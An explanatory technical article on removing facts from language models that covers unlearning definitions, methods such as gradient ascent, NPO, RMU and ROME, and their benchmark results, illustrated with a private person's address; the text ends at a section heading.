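# Removing facts from language models: thoroughness, loss of utility, cost at scale, repeated use and verification

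## What does it mean for a language model to forget a fact?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given some words, it computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. It does this using a fixed set of numbers called weights, and a large model has many billions of them. Whatever a chatbot can state without looking it up comes from these weights. Machine unlearning is research that tries to remove particular data or facts from a model after training.

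Suppose that Anna Keller, who holds no public office and has never been in the news, lived at 14 Linden Street until 2019. A stranger asks a chatbot where she lives and gets that address, and she wants the chatbot to stop giving it out.

Cases like hers do occur. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026) describes a journalist getting both from the chatbot, though both were out of date. When Futurism tried the names of private people on Grok, xAI's chatbot, seven prompts returned home addresses that had once been correct. Sherman (2026), writing for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, adds that the same test produced current home addresses for at least 10 of 33 people, and that the data could have come from old personal websites or public social media pages. None of these cases proves that the address was stored in the model's weights, because a chatbot with web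 search can return an address that its weights never contained.

### How a fact gets into the weights

During training, the model reads a stretch of text, predicts each next token, and then adjusts its weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. A page containing "Anna Keller, 14 Linden Street" changes a great many weights by a tiny amount, and the next page changes the same weights again to fit different text, so her address is never written into a slot of its own.

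*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) tracked this process by adding new facts to the training data of OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The probability of the right answer jumped each time the model trained on a fact, then fell as it trained on other text. The model learns a fact through many such small gains, each partly lost before the next. The gains were largest for the exact wording, smaller for paraphrases, and smallest for questions that required combining the fact with something else.

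A model is therefore much more likely to recall a fact that appears often in its training text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency in that text and the probability that an OLMo model recalled it. Anna's address appears rarely, so a model is less likely to have learned it, but rarity doesn't rule that out. In *LMEnt* (2025), Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues found that a small model still learned about 8% of the facts that appeared in only one to ten passages.

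The same work provides the best evidence of how widely a single fact can be scattered through training text. Gottesman and colleagues labelled every mention of a person, place or thing in English Wikipedia, about 400 million mentions in 10.5 million passages, and trained models on the result. One passage refers to the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, as "Buffalo Bills", "Buffalo" and "the team", and also uses "Buffalo" for the city. A plain text search can't distinguish the two uses of "Buffalo". When the search included every known alias, as few as 27% of its results were correct, compared with more than 97% for the labelled index. A model's ability to answer a question correlated most closely with the number of passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer, which exceeded a thousand for the most frequent facts.

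For Anna, the relevant passages are all those that connect her with Linden Street, in any wording, and nobody has a list of them. Wikipedia is also an easy case because it is tidy and editors have linked its names by hand. It makes up about 0.09% of the training text for OLMo-2, a later model in the same family.

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a model is not a database. An administrator can delete the database row that holds Anna's address and leave the others alone. In a model, the weights that help produce her address also help produce other addresses, text about other people named Anna, and grammatical English, and no one knows how to isolate their contribution to her address.

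### Forget set, retain set, reference model

Researchers define unlearning by comparison with a model that was not trained on the data to be removed. If $D$ is the training data and $A$ is the training algorithm, the original model is $A(D)$. The forget set $F$ is the part of $D$ to be removed, and the retain set $D \setminus F$ is the rest. The reference model is $A(D \setminus F)$, the result of the same training without $F$.

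An unlearning procedure $U$ takes the original model and the forget set and returns a new model. It is exact if

$$U(A(D), F) \;\text{ has the same distribution as }\; A(D \setminus F).$$

The definition uses distributions because training is partly random, for instance in the order of the documents. Two runs on identical data end with different weights, so the target is a probability distribution over models rather than a single correct model. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that matching answers on a finite list of prompts does not satisfy the definition.

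The obvious exact method is to discard the model and retrain on $D \setminus F$. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, call this computationally infeasible in most cases for models with billions of parameters. Approximate unlearning instead uses an update that takes less compute and brings $U(A(D), F)$ close to the reference model by some measure of distance. Mathematicians can prove a bound on that distance for some simpler kinds of model, but there is usually no proof for language models, so developers have to rely on tests.

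Xu and colleagues' definition measures the distance between the two models' weights, while *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) compares their output probabilities. *SoK* accepts as unlearning even a method that only adds an instruction to the prompt and leaves every weight unchanged. Under this definition, a model could count as having unlearned the address even if the address is still in its weights.

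Both definitions also take $F$ as given, but in practice much of the difficulty lies in choosing it. Anna names a fact, but she does not know which pages it came from, and often the developer does not know either. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) separates a "real" forget set, the passages that were in the training data, from an "ideal" one that also includes paraphrases and statements that imply the same thing, whether or not anyone ever wrote them down. *Confess What You Know* (2026) traces failures of unlearning to forget sets that do not match what the model holds. A set can omit facts that the model would still state, or include facts that it never held, which wastes effort.

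### Five acts that are easy to confuse

Anna writes to the company, and the company replies that it has removed her address. It might mean any of five things.

The company may have deleted a training record by erasing the web page with her address from the stored training text. This doesn't change the model's weights, which were computed months earlier, so the chatbot still gives the same answer. The deletion takes effect only when the company trains a new model on the cleaned text.

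It may have suppressed the answer, either with a filter that catches "14 Linden Street" in the model's output or with extra training that makes the model decline questions about her home. The address may still be recoverable from the model. Filtering also has a drawback, Bogen and colleagues note, because the operator may need to keep a copy of the personal information for the filter to match.

Knowledge editing would replace the association between Anna and Linden Street with a different one. Her current address would be worse than the old one, and an invented address may belong to somebody else. (In a dozen of Futurism's trials, Grok gave out addresses and other details for people other than the one in question.) Editing suits facts that have a suitable replacement. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes editing from unlearning by their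 effects on probabilities. Editing raises the probability of one chosen replacement, while unlearning lowers the probability of the unwanted answer and leaves open what takes its place.

Unlearning in the strict sense changes the model so that it behaves as if Anna Keller's address had never been in the training data. The model should then respond as the reference model would, which might mean admitting ignorance or guessing. It should not refuse only when asked about her, because the stranger could infer from such a refusal that there is something to find.

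The last possibility is that the company cleared its application's stored data. Products built around a model keep chat histories, saved notes, search indexes and temporary copies. If a friend of Anna's once typed her address into an assistant with a memory feature, the assistant may have saved it as a note. Deleting that note does not change the model's weights, and even perfect unlearning would not delete the note.

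### A document is not a fact

If the company finds the page with Anna's address, deletes it, and trains the whole model again, that is exact unlearning of the page by the definition above. The new model may still give out the address.

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token sequences that a model could complete word for word from the first 25 tokens. They then removed those sequences from the training data and trained again from scratch. The retrained models still completed about 40% of the sequences verbatim. Some of these sequences had near-duplicates elsewhere in the data, others remained in the data as shorter fragments, and others followed a pattern, such as counting, that any decent model could continue.

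A stricter filter, which also removed partial matches, reduced the figure to about 1%. This helps anyone who wants a particular passage removed, but it helps Anna less, because a filter that matches shared strings of words will miss "the Kellers' place, the corner house on Linden".

Other documents are only half of the problem. A model can also reach a fact from different facts that it has every right to keep. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give a family example: from "Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross" and "Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross" it follows, under the rules they use, that Wyatt is Camila's child. Removing only the last statement is superficial. They call a fact $k$ deeply unlearned if

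$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U_k,\, R),$$

where $K$ is the set of facts the model held, $U_k$ the set that the method removed, $R$ a list of rules of inference, and $\Omega$ everything that follows from the remaining facts by those rules.

In Anna's case, the model may hold that she shared a house with her brother Paul until 2019, and that Paul lived at 14 Linden Street. The target can be deduced from these two facts together, so one of them has to be removed as well. There is usually more than one way to prevent such deductions. Wu and colleagues invented a family network of 100 people and found that, for over half of its facts, there were between 6 and 17 different minimal sets of facts whose removal would prevent the deduction. Each choice removes something that nobody complained about, here perhaps a fact about Paul. The four methods they tried, on models that are now old and small,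 either left the target deducible or destroyed more than 20% of the unrelated facts, even with only one target.

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) found that a model can sometimes put such pieces together itself, so the stranger might not have to. The experiment fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, only on noisy distances between known cities and a place called "City 50337". All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away from it. Without the distances in its prompt, the model could then answer that City 50337 was Paris and name foods that people eat there. The ability was unreliable, but GPT-4 was better at it than GPT-3.5, and models have improved a lot since. Anna's walk to work, her bus stop and her view of the church would serve the same purpose as the distances.

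How far down such chains a removal ought to go is a real disagreement, and it depends on who is asking.

### Who asks for removal, and what would satisfy them

Anna's complaint is about privacy, which can mean two things. If she fears that a stranger will come to her door, the removal succeeds only if no one can get her address out of the model with any phrasing or chain of hints, so retraining without one web page is not enough. If she objects to the company using her data without consent, retraining without that data may be enough. Bogen and colleagues observe that it may then not matter if the model can still infer things about her from data that others agreed to share.

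A novelist or a newspaper would make a copyright claim. In United States law, copyright protects expression but not facts or ideas, so the model may still state what happens in a novel as long as it does not produce text substantially similar to the book. Even that is hard to ensure by deleting training data. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because those pictures include people's own photographs with the character in them.

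Requests to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more harmful, usually don't concern a specific document. The requester wants to remove an ability that depends largely on ordinary biology that students need. Removal succeeds if a capable, determined person cannot get useful help from the model. Ren and colleagues suggest that suppressing outputs may be sufficient. That seems right only if the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, because anyone who can download and retrain the model can recover the hidden knowledge.

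Outdated facts require the least thorough removal. Liu, He and colleagues study programming models that recommend functions which software libraries have since retired. An earlier study they cite found that 37.4% of the library calls GPT-3.5 wrote were to such functions. The programmer wants current code and does not mind if the old function can still be recovered from the model. Fully removing some outdated facts would be a mistake, because a model should still be able to name the previous prime minister, for example.

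### Four criteria that pull against one another

Thoroughness is how completely the fact is removed, under every kind of access that matters to the requester. Utility is how well the model retains its other knowledge and abilities. Scalability is how the quality of removal and the resources it requires change as the number of facts or the size of the model grows. Sustainability is how well earlier removals and the model's abilities hold up as more requests arrive and the developer updates the model.

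Thoroughness conflicts with utility because facts share weights and support one another. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tested this on two recent models with facts about the characters in the Harry Potter novels. They scored how far a method had broken the chains of facts from which a target fact could follow, from 0 (untouched) to 1 (fully broken). On Gemma4-31B, an open model from Google, one common method scored 0.387 when it trained only against the target facts, and the model's answers to about 93% of questions on neighbouring facts stayed the same. When the method also trained against all the supporting facts found by a search, the score rose to 0.999, but the share of unchanged answers fell to about 20%. Carefully choosing which supporting facts to remove gave a score of 0.583 and left 84% of answers unchanged.

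The high score is less impressive than it looks because it measures confidence in the kind of fact that the method was suppressing. The damage to neighbouring facts is harder to dismiss, though it varies by model. On Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, the thorough version of the same method left 61% of the neighbouring answers intact. Liu, He and colleagues found a similar trade-off in code, where several of the methods that suppressed retired functions most strongly also did the most harm to other output.

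The results get worse as more facts are removed. With carefully chosen cuts on the Qwen model, the average score fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200, although Wang and colleagues suspect that their search found fewer of the supporting chains for the added targets. Full retraining would avoid most of the damage to neighbouring facts, but no developer could afford it for each request. A loss that is tolerable after Anna's request may not be tolerable after ten thousand more, especially if the next update brings in new web text containing her old address.

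## How are facts removed from a trained model or overwritten in it?

Most removal methods train the finished model a little further. A company whose model holds Anna's address would choose a loss, a number that gets lower as the model gets closer to the wanted behaviour, and adjust the weights in small steps that reduce it. Xu and colleagues give the usual form as

$$J(\theta') = \lambda_f L_f(\theta') + \lambda_r L_r(\theta') + \gamma\,\Omega(\theta', \theta),$$

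where $\theta$ stands for the original weights and $\theta'$ for the weights during adjustment. The forget loss $L_f$ falls as the model gets worse at reproducing the forget set. The retain loss $L_r$ rises if the model gets worse at text that it should keep. The term $\Omega$ penalises large moves away from the original weights, and many methods leave it out. The multipliers $\lambda_f$, $\lambda_r$ and $\gamma$ set the balance.

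Developers commonly use one of two retain losses. One is the ordinary training loss, applied to the retain set. The other penalises any change in the model's next-token probabilities on that text, measured by KL divergence. Both protect only what the retain set covers. Nobody can list everything a large model can do, so the company picks a sample. If the sample contains no street addresses, neither loss stops the model from losing the town hall's address along with Anna's.

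### Gradient ascent

The simplest forget loss reverses ordinary training. Ordinary training uses gradient descent to reduce the prediction loss $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. Gradient ascent increases this loss instead, so each step makes "14 Linden Street" less probable after "Anna Keller lives at". This is meant to undo the original learning.

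Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Negative Preference Optimization*. If $p$ is the probability the model gives to the answer, the loss $-\log p$ is 4.6 when $p$ is 0.01 and 13.8 when $p$ is one in a million, and it keeps growing as $p$ falls. In a simple classifier, the step for an input $x$ is proportional to $(1-p)x$. Ordinary training moves $p$ toward 1, so the steps shrink to nothing, but ascent moves $p$ toward 0, so the steps grow to full size and stay there long after the model has lost the answer. The weights keep changing at a constant rate, which damages unrelated abilities.

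Zhang and colleagues observed this on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat, an open model from Meta, on all the authors and then tried to make it unlearn some of them. When they targeted only two authors, the model came closest to the reference model at the sixth step of gradient ascent and then deteriorated sharply. Models in this state tend to produce repeated words or gibberish. A developer could stop early, but the best stopping point varied from case to case, and Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in it.

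A retain loss limits the damage, but it is hard to balance against forgetting. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried to remove BBC news articles from a model with 7 billion parameters and scored its answers from 0 to 100 by their overlap with the correct ones. The reference model scored 33 on questions about the forgotten articles and 55 on questions about the retained ones. Gradient ascent alone reduced both scores to 0. Adding direct training on the retain set gave scores of 31 and 27, so the model forgot about the right amount but scored only half as well as the reference model on the retained articles. The KL version gave 50 and 45, so the model could still answer many of the questions it should have failed.

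### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues proposed a forget loss that loses its force as the answer disappears. They started from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that developers use to make chatbots more helpful. DPO trains on pairs of answers to the same question and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. In unlearning there is a bad answer, the one to forget, but no good one. Dropping the good answer from the DPO formula leaves negative preference optimization (NPO):

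$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\!\left[\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{p}{p_0}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model being adjusted gives to the whole unwanted answer, $p_0$ is the probability the original model gave to it, $\mathbb{E}_F$ is the average over the forget set, and $\beta$ is a positive setting. Unlike the loss in gradient ascent, this loss cannot go below zero.

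Each NPO step points in the same direction as a gradient ascent step, multiplied by a weight

$$W = \frac{2p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta}+p_0^{\beta}}.$$

At the start $p = p_0$ and $W = 1$, so NPO and gradient ascent begin identically. With $\beta = 1$, once the answer is a hundred times less probable than it was, $W$ is about 0.02 and that example barely changes the model's weights. With a smaller $\beta$, $W$ falls more slowly. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Lee and colleagues used, the same drop in probability leaves $W$ at 0.77, and as $\beta$ approaches zero NPO becomes gradient ascent.

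For a simple statistical model, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. There is no such proof for language models. Of the methods they tried on TOFU, only NPO with a retain loss stayed statistically close to the reference model when forgetting 20 authors, while keeping most of the model's utility. To their surprise, strengthening the retain loss at first improved the forgetting too, though strengthening it further eventually weakened the forgetting. They guess that the retain loss helps by preserving the form of an answer while NPO changes its content, so that the model names a wrong birthplace in a normal sentence, as the reference model would.

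NPO slows the collapse but doesn't reliably prevent it. In Lee and colleagues' news experiment, NPO without a retain loss also ended at 0 on both scores. With direct training on the retain set, it preserved more of the knowledge meant to be kept than gradient ascent did (40 against 27), but it also left much more of the knowledge meant to be forgotten (55 against 31).

Later variants adjust the weighting. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these, SimNPO, as the strongest current method of this kind. SimNPO drops $p_0$, so it doesn't need the original model, and it divides the logarithm of $p$ by the length of the answer. The brake then depends only on the answer's current probability per token.

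A remaining weakness is that these losses penalize every token in the answer. In "Anna Keller lives at 14 Linden Street", only "14" and "Linden" carry the secret, but the training also makes "lives at" less probable. In *Unlearning What Matters*, Wu and Zhou (2026) try to identify the tokens that matter by hiding the nouns in the question and measuring how much each answer token's probability changes. They combine this measure with the model's uncertainty at each token to score the tokens, then restrict unlearning to the highest-scoring ones or give those more weight. This improved both forgetting and utility on three models, for methods including gradient ascent and NPO.

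### Training on plausible alternatives

NPO lowers the probability of one answer without teaching the model what to produce instead. *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the nonsense that such models often produce to this lack of guidance. Zhang and colleagues found that a model trained to answer "I don't know" instead also starts to claim it doesn't know the answers to common-sense questions.

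Alternate preference optimization (AltPO) supplies the missing good answer. For each question in the forget set, a model generates answers that are plausible but different from the true one. Training then minimises

$$L_{\text{AltPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{y_a}\big[L_{\text{DPO}}(y_a, y_f \mid x_f)\big] + w_r\big(-\log p(y_r \mid x_r)\big),$$

where $x_f$ is the question, $y_f$ the answer to forget and $y_a$ an invented alternative. The second term is a retain loss on a question $x_r$ and its correct answer $y_r$, with weight $w_r$.

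The method uses several alternative answers for each question because a model given only one tends to learn it as a new fact, and would confidently give 9 Mill Road as Anna's address. Using many alternatives spreads the probability across them, much as it would be spread in a reference model whose training data never included her name.

### Scrambling the internal representation

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer produces a representation of every token, a list of thousands of numbers that later layers use to predict what comes next. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains the model to corrupt these numbers partway up the stack, but only for text on the unwanted subject.

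The developer chooses a layer, a random direction $u$ and a strength $c$, then trains some of the lower layers. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) gives the loss, which in simplified notation is

$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{F}\,\lVert h(t) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\,\lVert h(t) - h_0(t) \rVert^2 .$$

Here $h(t)$ is the representation of token $t$ at the chosen layer, $h_0(t)$ is the original model's representation of it at that layer, $R$ is the retain set and $\alpha$ is the weight of the retain term. Training moves the representation of every token in the forget text towards the same meaningless vector, so the later layers receive no useful information, while keeping the representations of retain text where they were.

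The direction has to be random but fixed. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) compared a fixed vector with one redrawn at every step, using a method closely related to RMU. The fixed vector reduced accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, from 54.4% to 26.5%, which is about chance. Unlearning failed with the redrawn vector because successive updates were in unrelated directions and cancelled out.

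RMU suits broad subjects better than single facts. Xu and colleagues report that it reduced the biology and cybersecurity scores of Zephyr-7B, an open model, while largely preserving its score on MMLU, a general exam. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* found that RMU is very sensitive to keywords. Once a prompt contains a hazardous concept, RMU distorts the representations of all later tokens, which causes its side effects. If a company used RMU to remove facts about Anna, a long letter that mentioned her once near the top could get a garbled reply about everything below.

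The results also depend on the settings. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) tunes the target layer, the trainable layers and the strength separately. Adaptive RMU, which *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes, scales the strength to the size of the original representation. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that a random direction ignores which features carry the unwanted knowledge. Its method still uses a random direction, a list of plus and minus ones, but chooses where to apply the push with a map of important features. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), much of RMU's push falls along the main directions in which representations vary, which makes the change easy to reverse with further training.

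### Subtracting a task vector

Task-vector unlearning first makes the problem worse. The developer trains a copy of the model on the forget set until it overfits, then calculates how each weight changed. If $\theta$ is the original set of weights and $\theta_+$ the overtrained set, the difference $\theta_+ - \theta$ is the task vector, and the unlearned model is

$$\theta' = \theta - (\theta_+ - \theta).$$

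If training on Anna's page raised a weight by 0.001, the method sets that weight 0.001 below its starting value. The method uses no retain loss and trains only the copy.

Task vectors had little effect in Lee and colleagues' measurements, although the paper's introduction calls them especially effective. On the news articles, the score for verbatim continuation fell from 58.4 to 57.2, and the score for questions about the articles rose slightly. On the Harry Potter books, verbatim continuation fell from 99.8 to 99.7. The model kept its utility because so little had changed. A likely reason for the small change on the books is that the model had already memorised them almost perfectly, so the extra training barely moved the weights and left little to subtract.

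They also tested a version of Who's Harry Potter, a method that does the subtraction on output probabilities. When the overtrained copy gives a token a higher probability than the original model does, the combined system lowers that token's probability. This reduced the score for verbatim continuation of the books to 18.0, but the score on questions about their content only fell from 59.4 to 55.7. A novelist with a copyright claim might accept that result, but Anna would not, because her complaint is about the content.

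### Overwriting a fact with ROME

Knowledge editing calculates a change to the weights from a theory about where the model keeps its facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) based their theory on an experiment called causal tracing. They gave GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded every internal representation. They then ran each prompt again with noise added to the subject's name, which made the right answer less likely. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored the original representation at one token and one layer, and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back.

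Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the layer 15 representation at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect came from the layer's feed-forward module, which processes each token separately. Attention, which moves information between tokens, contributed much less.

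Meng and colleagues therefore treat a middle feed-forward module as a memory. The module ends in a matrix $W$. The vector $k$ that enters the matrix acts as a key, which identifies the subject, and the output $v = Wk$ is the value, which encodes what the model has learned about that subject. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), looks for a new matrix $\hat W$ that returns a chosen value $v_*$ for one key $k_*$ and disturbs the existing keys $K$ and values $V$ as little as possible:

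$$\text{minimise } \lVert \hat W K - V \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_* .$$

This problem has an exact solution, so the insertion itself needs no gradual training:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}, \qquad C = KK^{\top}.$$

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives $Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*) = v_*$, as required. The added term is a column of numbers times a row of numbers, called a rank-one matrix. Nobody can list all the keys in a model, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text.

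### Replacing a mayor

Suppose that a model holds that Karl Brandt is the mayor of Eastford, an invented town, and that Ines Moreau has just taken over.

To find the key for Eastford, ROME generates 50 short random texts, puts "Eastford" at the end of each, and averages the vectors that enter $W$ at the last token of the name. To find the value, an optimiser searches for a vector that, when it replaces the module's output, makes the model continue "The mayor of Eastford is" with "Ines Moreau". The same key also serves for the town's river and population, so a penalty keeps the continuation of "Eastford is a" close to what it was. The formula then uses the key and value to change $W$.

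A two-dimensional example shows what the factor $C^{-1}$ does. Suppose Eastford's key is $(1, 0)$, its current value is $(1, 0)$, meaning Brandt, and its new value is $(0, 1)$, meaning Moreau. The neighbouring town of Westford has the key $(0.6, 0.8)$, which overlaps with Eastford's because the two names occur in similar text. Without $C^{-1}$, the edit would also shift Westford's value by $0.6 \times (-1, 1)$, which is 60% of the change from Brandt to Moreau. If $C$ includes both towns, then $C^{-1}k_* = (1, -0.75)$. Its dot product with Westford's key is $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$, so Westford keeps its own mayor. A real module has thousands of dimensions but stores facts about far more subjects than that, so an edit can't leave all the other subjects exactly unchanged.

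Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 false statements. After every edit, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and it did so for 96% of rephrased prompts. For neighbouring subjects, the share of cases in which the correct answer was more probable fell from 78% to 75%. On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, plain fine-tuning also made every new answer more probable than the old one, but it reduced the share for neighbouring subjects from 83% to 10%.

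The model's information about Eastford is still inconsistent after the edit. The prompt "Karl Brandt is the mayor of" starts from Brandt's key, which ROME has not edited, so the model may still answer "Eastford". "Ines Moreau is the mayor of" also needs its own edit. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their edits work in only one direction and that an edited model generates fabricated supporting details. When they changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model generated the claim that he had invented the first vaccine.

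ROME handles one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), inserts many at once, about a hundred times as many as earlier methods could. It collects the new keys in a matrix $K_1$ and the new values in $V_1$, and calculates

$$\hat W = W + (V_1 - WK_1)\,K_1^{\top}\,(C + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}.$$

MEMIT compromises between the new facts and the old ones, and spreads the change over several middle layers so that no single matrix has to change much. Because of this compromise, some edits fail. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found such failures with MEMIT but not with ROME, and found that both methods damaged neighbouring facts as edits accumulated. MEMIT's edits also work in only one direction.

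Editing can serve as removal if it makes the model answer "unknown" or something harmless. Wu and Zhou consider it effective for particular facts and less suited to broad abilities such as hazardous biology. However, edits can leave traces. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that the rank-one form of a ROME update can reveal which layer was edited, and the edited matrix can reveal what kind of fact was changed. Someone who downloaded the model might therefore learn that its developer had changed an address.

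### Leaving the weights alone

To respond quickly to Anna's letter, a company could add a line to the hidden instructions that precede every conversation, telling the model not to give out her address. In-context unlearning (ICUL) adds examples to the prompt instead of an instruction. When a question from the forget set arrives, the system puts it in the prompt with a wrong answer, adds other questions with correct answers, and then repeats the original question. This works without access to the weights, but the system must first recognise that the question is in the forget set, and the examples take up space in the prompt.

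Soft prompting puts a short series of learned vectors, instead of words, in front of the user's text. These vectors need not correspond to real words. The developer trains them with a forget loss and a retain loss, as in the methods above, but keeps the model's weights fixed.

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) used TOFU and Llama-3.2-3B to compare both with four methods that change the weights. Their main score, forget quality, comes from a statistical test of whether the model behaves differently from the reference model on the forget set. A score near 1 means they detected no difference.

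| Method | 40 questions to forget | 200 questions | 400 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.088 | 0.006 |
| Soft prompts | 0.266 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.466 | 0.581 |
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.965 | 0.942 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.924 | 0.984 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.988 | 0.994 |

The collapse in the top two rows had been easy to miss because soft prompting's score on the accuracy measure its inventors used fell only from 64% to 60% over the same range. Soft prompts also reduced the model's utility by about half. Low forget quality means that the model does not resemble one that never saw the data. This is not always a failure for the person who made the request, since a company that only wants to prevent an address from being displayed may not need that resemblance.

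Filters aim at this narrower goal. A company can filter the model's output, and it can also use an input detector to refuse or redirect questions about the forget set. In O³, a system described by Xu and colleagues, the detector controls a small set of additional weights that suppress the forgotten material. The detector's accuracy limits how well such a system works. Instructions, soft prompts and filters all suppress material rather than remove it, so anyone with a copy of the original weights can run the model without these measures.

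### Does an update reach the weights that hold the fact?

Meng and colleagues' ROME edits worked best in the middle layers and at the last token of the subject's name, as causal tracing had suggested. This does not prove that facts are stored there, because a successful edit only shows that a new fact can be written in a certain place, and the old one may have been somewhere else. Boglioni and colleagues cite work led by Peter Hase in 2023 and by Hwiyeong Lee in 2025, which found that targeting the parameters picked out by a localization method does not explain why editing or unlearning succeeds.

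Some methods still try to locate knowledge before removing it. PISCES, which Xu and colleagues describe, uses a sparse autoencoder to split a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret, then edits the feed-forward weights linked to an unwanted concept. It misses anything the features don't capture and doesn't change the attention weights.

Nobody could check localization methods properly, because nobody had an independent record of which weights hold which fact. Comparing one method with another only shows whether they agree. Boglioni and colleagues avoided this problem in LACUNA by choosing which weights would hold the facts before the model learned them.

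They used two open OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and 1,200 invented people with e-mail addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licence numbers. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own randomly scattered 5% of the eligible weights. When the model trained on text about someone in a group, only that group's weights could change. Training on ordinary text, mixed in to preserve general ability, could change all of them. The 5% was close to the minimum, because models given 1% or 2% didn't memorise enough to be useful. Three groups made up the forget set, and the other three made up the retain set.

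Boglioni and colleagues measured how well the weight changes made by unlearning identified the weights that held the forget set. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight that held the forget set ranks above a randomly chosen one that didn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They tried several ways of ranking the changes and used the best score for each method. They also built an oracle, which is given the correct weights and changes only those, using gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set.

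These are the results for e-mail addresses in the larger model:

| Method | Forget-set tokens still correct | Retain-set tokens still correct | Change in MMLU (points) | Localization score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit (a descendant of ROME and MEMIT) | 37.1% | 69.2% | +0.2 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex (uses gradients to choose modules) | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 9.8% | 100% | −28.8 | 0.512 |
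| Oracle | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 | 0.911 |

None of the real methods found the right weights, and the scores were similar for the other kinds of personal data and for the smaller model. MemFlex matches the oracle in every column except the last, so these behavioural tests would not have distinguished them. The match is weaker than it looks, because the probability of the retained answers fell almost to zero with MemFlex. SimNPO made the model forget nearly as much as the oracle did, but the model's score on a general exam fell by almost 29 points. When Boglioni and colleagues then trained the models on other people's data, fewer of the forgotten e-mail addresses came back with the oracle than with the other methods. For phone and licence numbers, SimNPO did as well as the oracle.

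The low scores partly reflect the design. A rank-one update changes nearly every entry in its matrix, so a method descended from ROME could hardly single out weights scattered at random. Real training also doesn't confine a person's details to 5% of the weights, and Boglioni and colleagues accept that an ordinary model may not store them in any compact place. The oracle's results show what precise removal could achieve if such a place existed, and suggest that developers who have to train on sensitive data should confine it to chosen weights or modules from the start. This would not help with a model that has already learned Anna's address.

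## How is a removal scored?

Much of the evidence on unlearning comes from two benchmarks published in 2024, TOFU and MUSE. In both, researchers fine-tune a model on known text, apply a removal method to part of that text (the forget set), and compare the result with a reference model fine-tuned without the forget set. Fine-tuning is a short extra round of training on a finished model, so making the reference model takes little compute.

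### Two hundred invented authors

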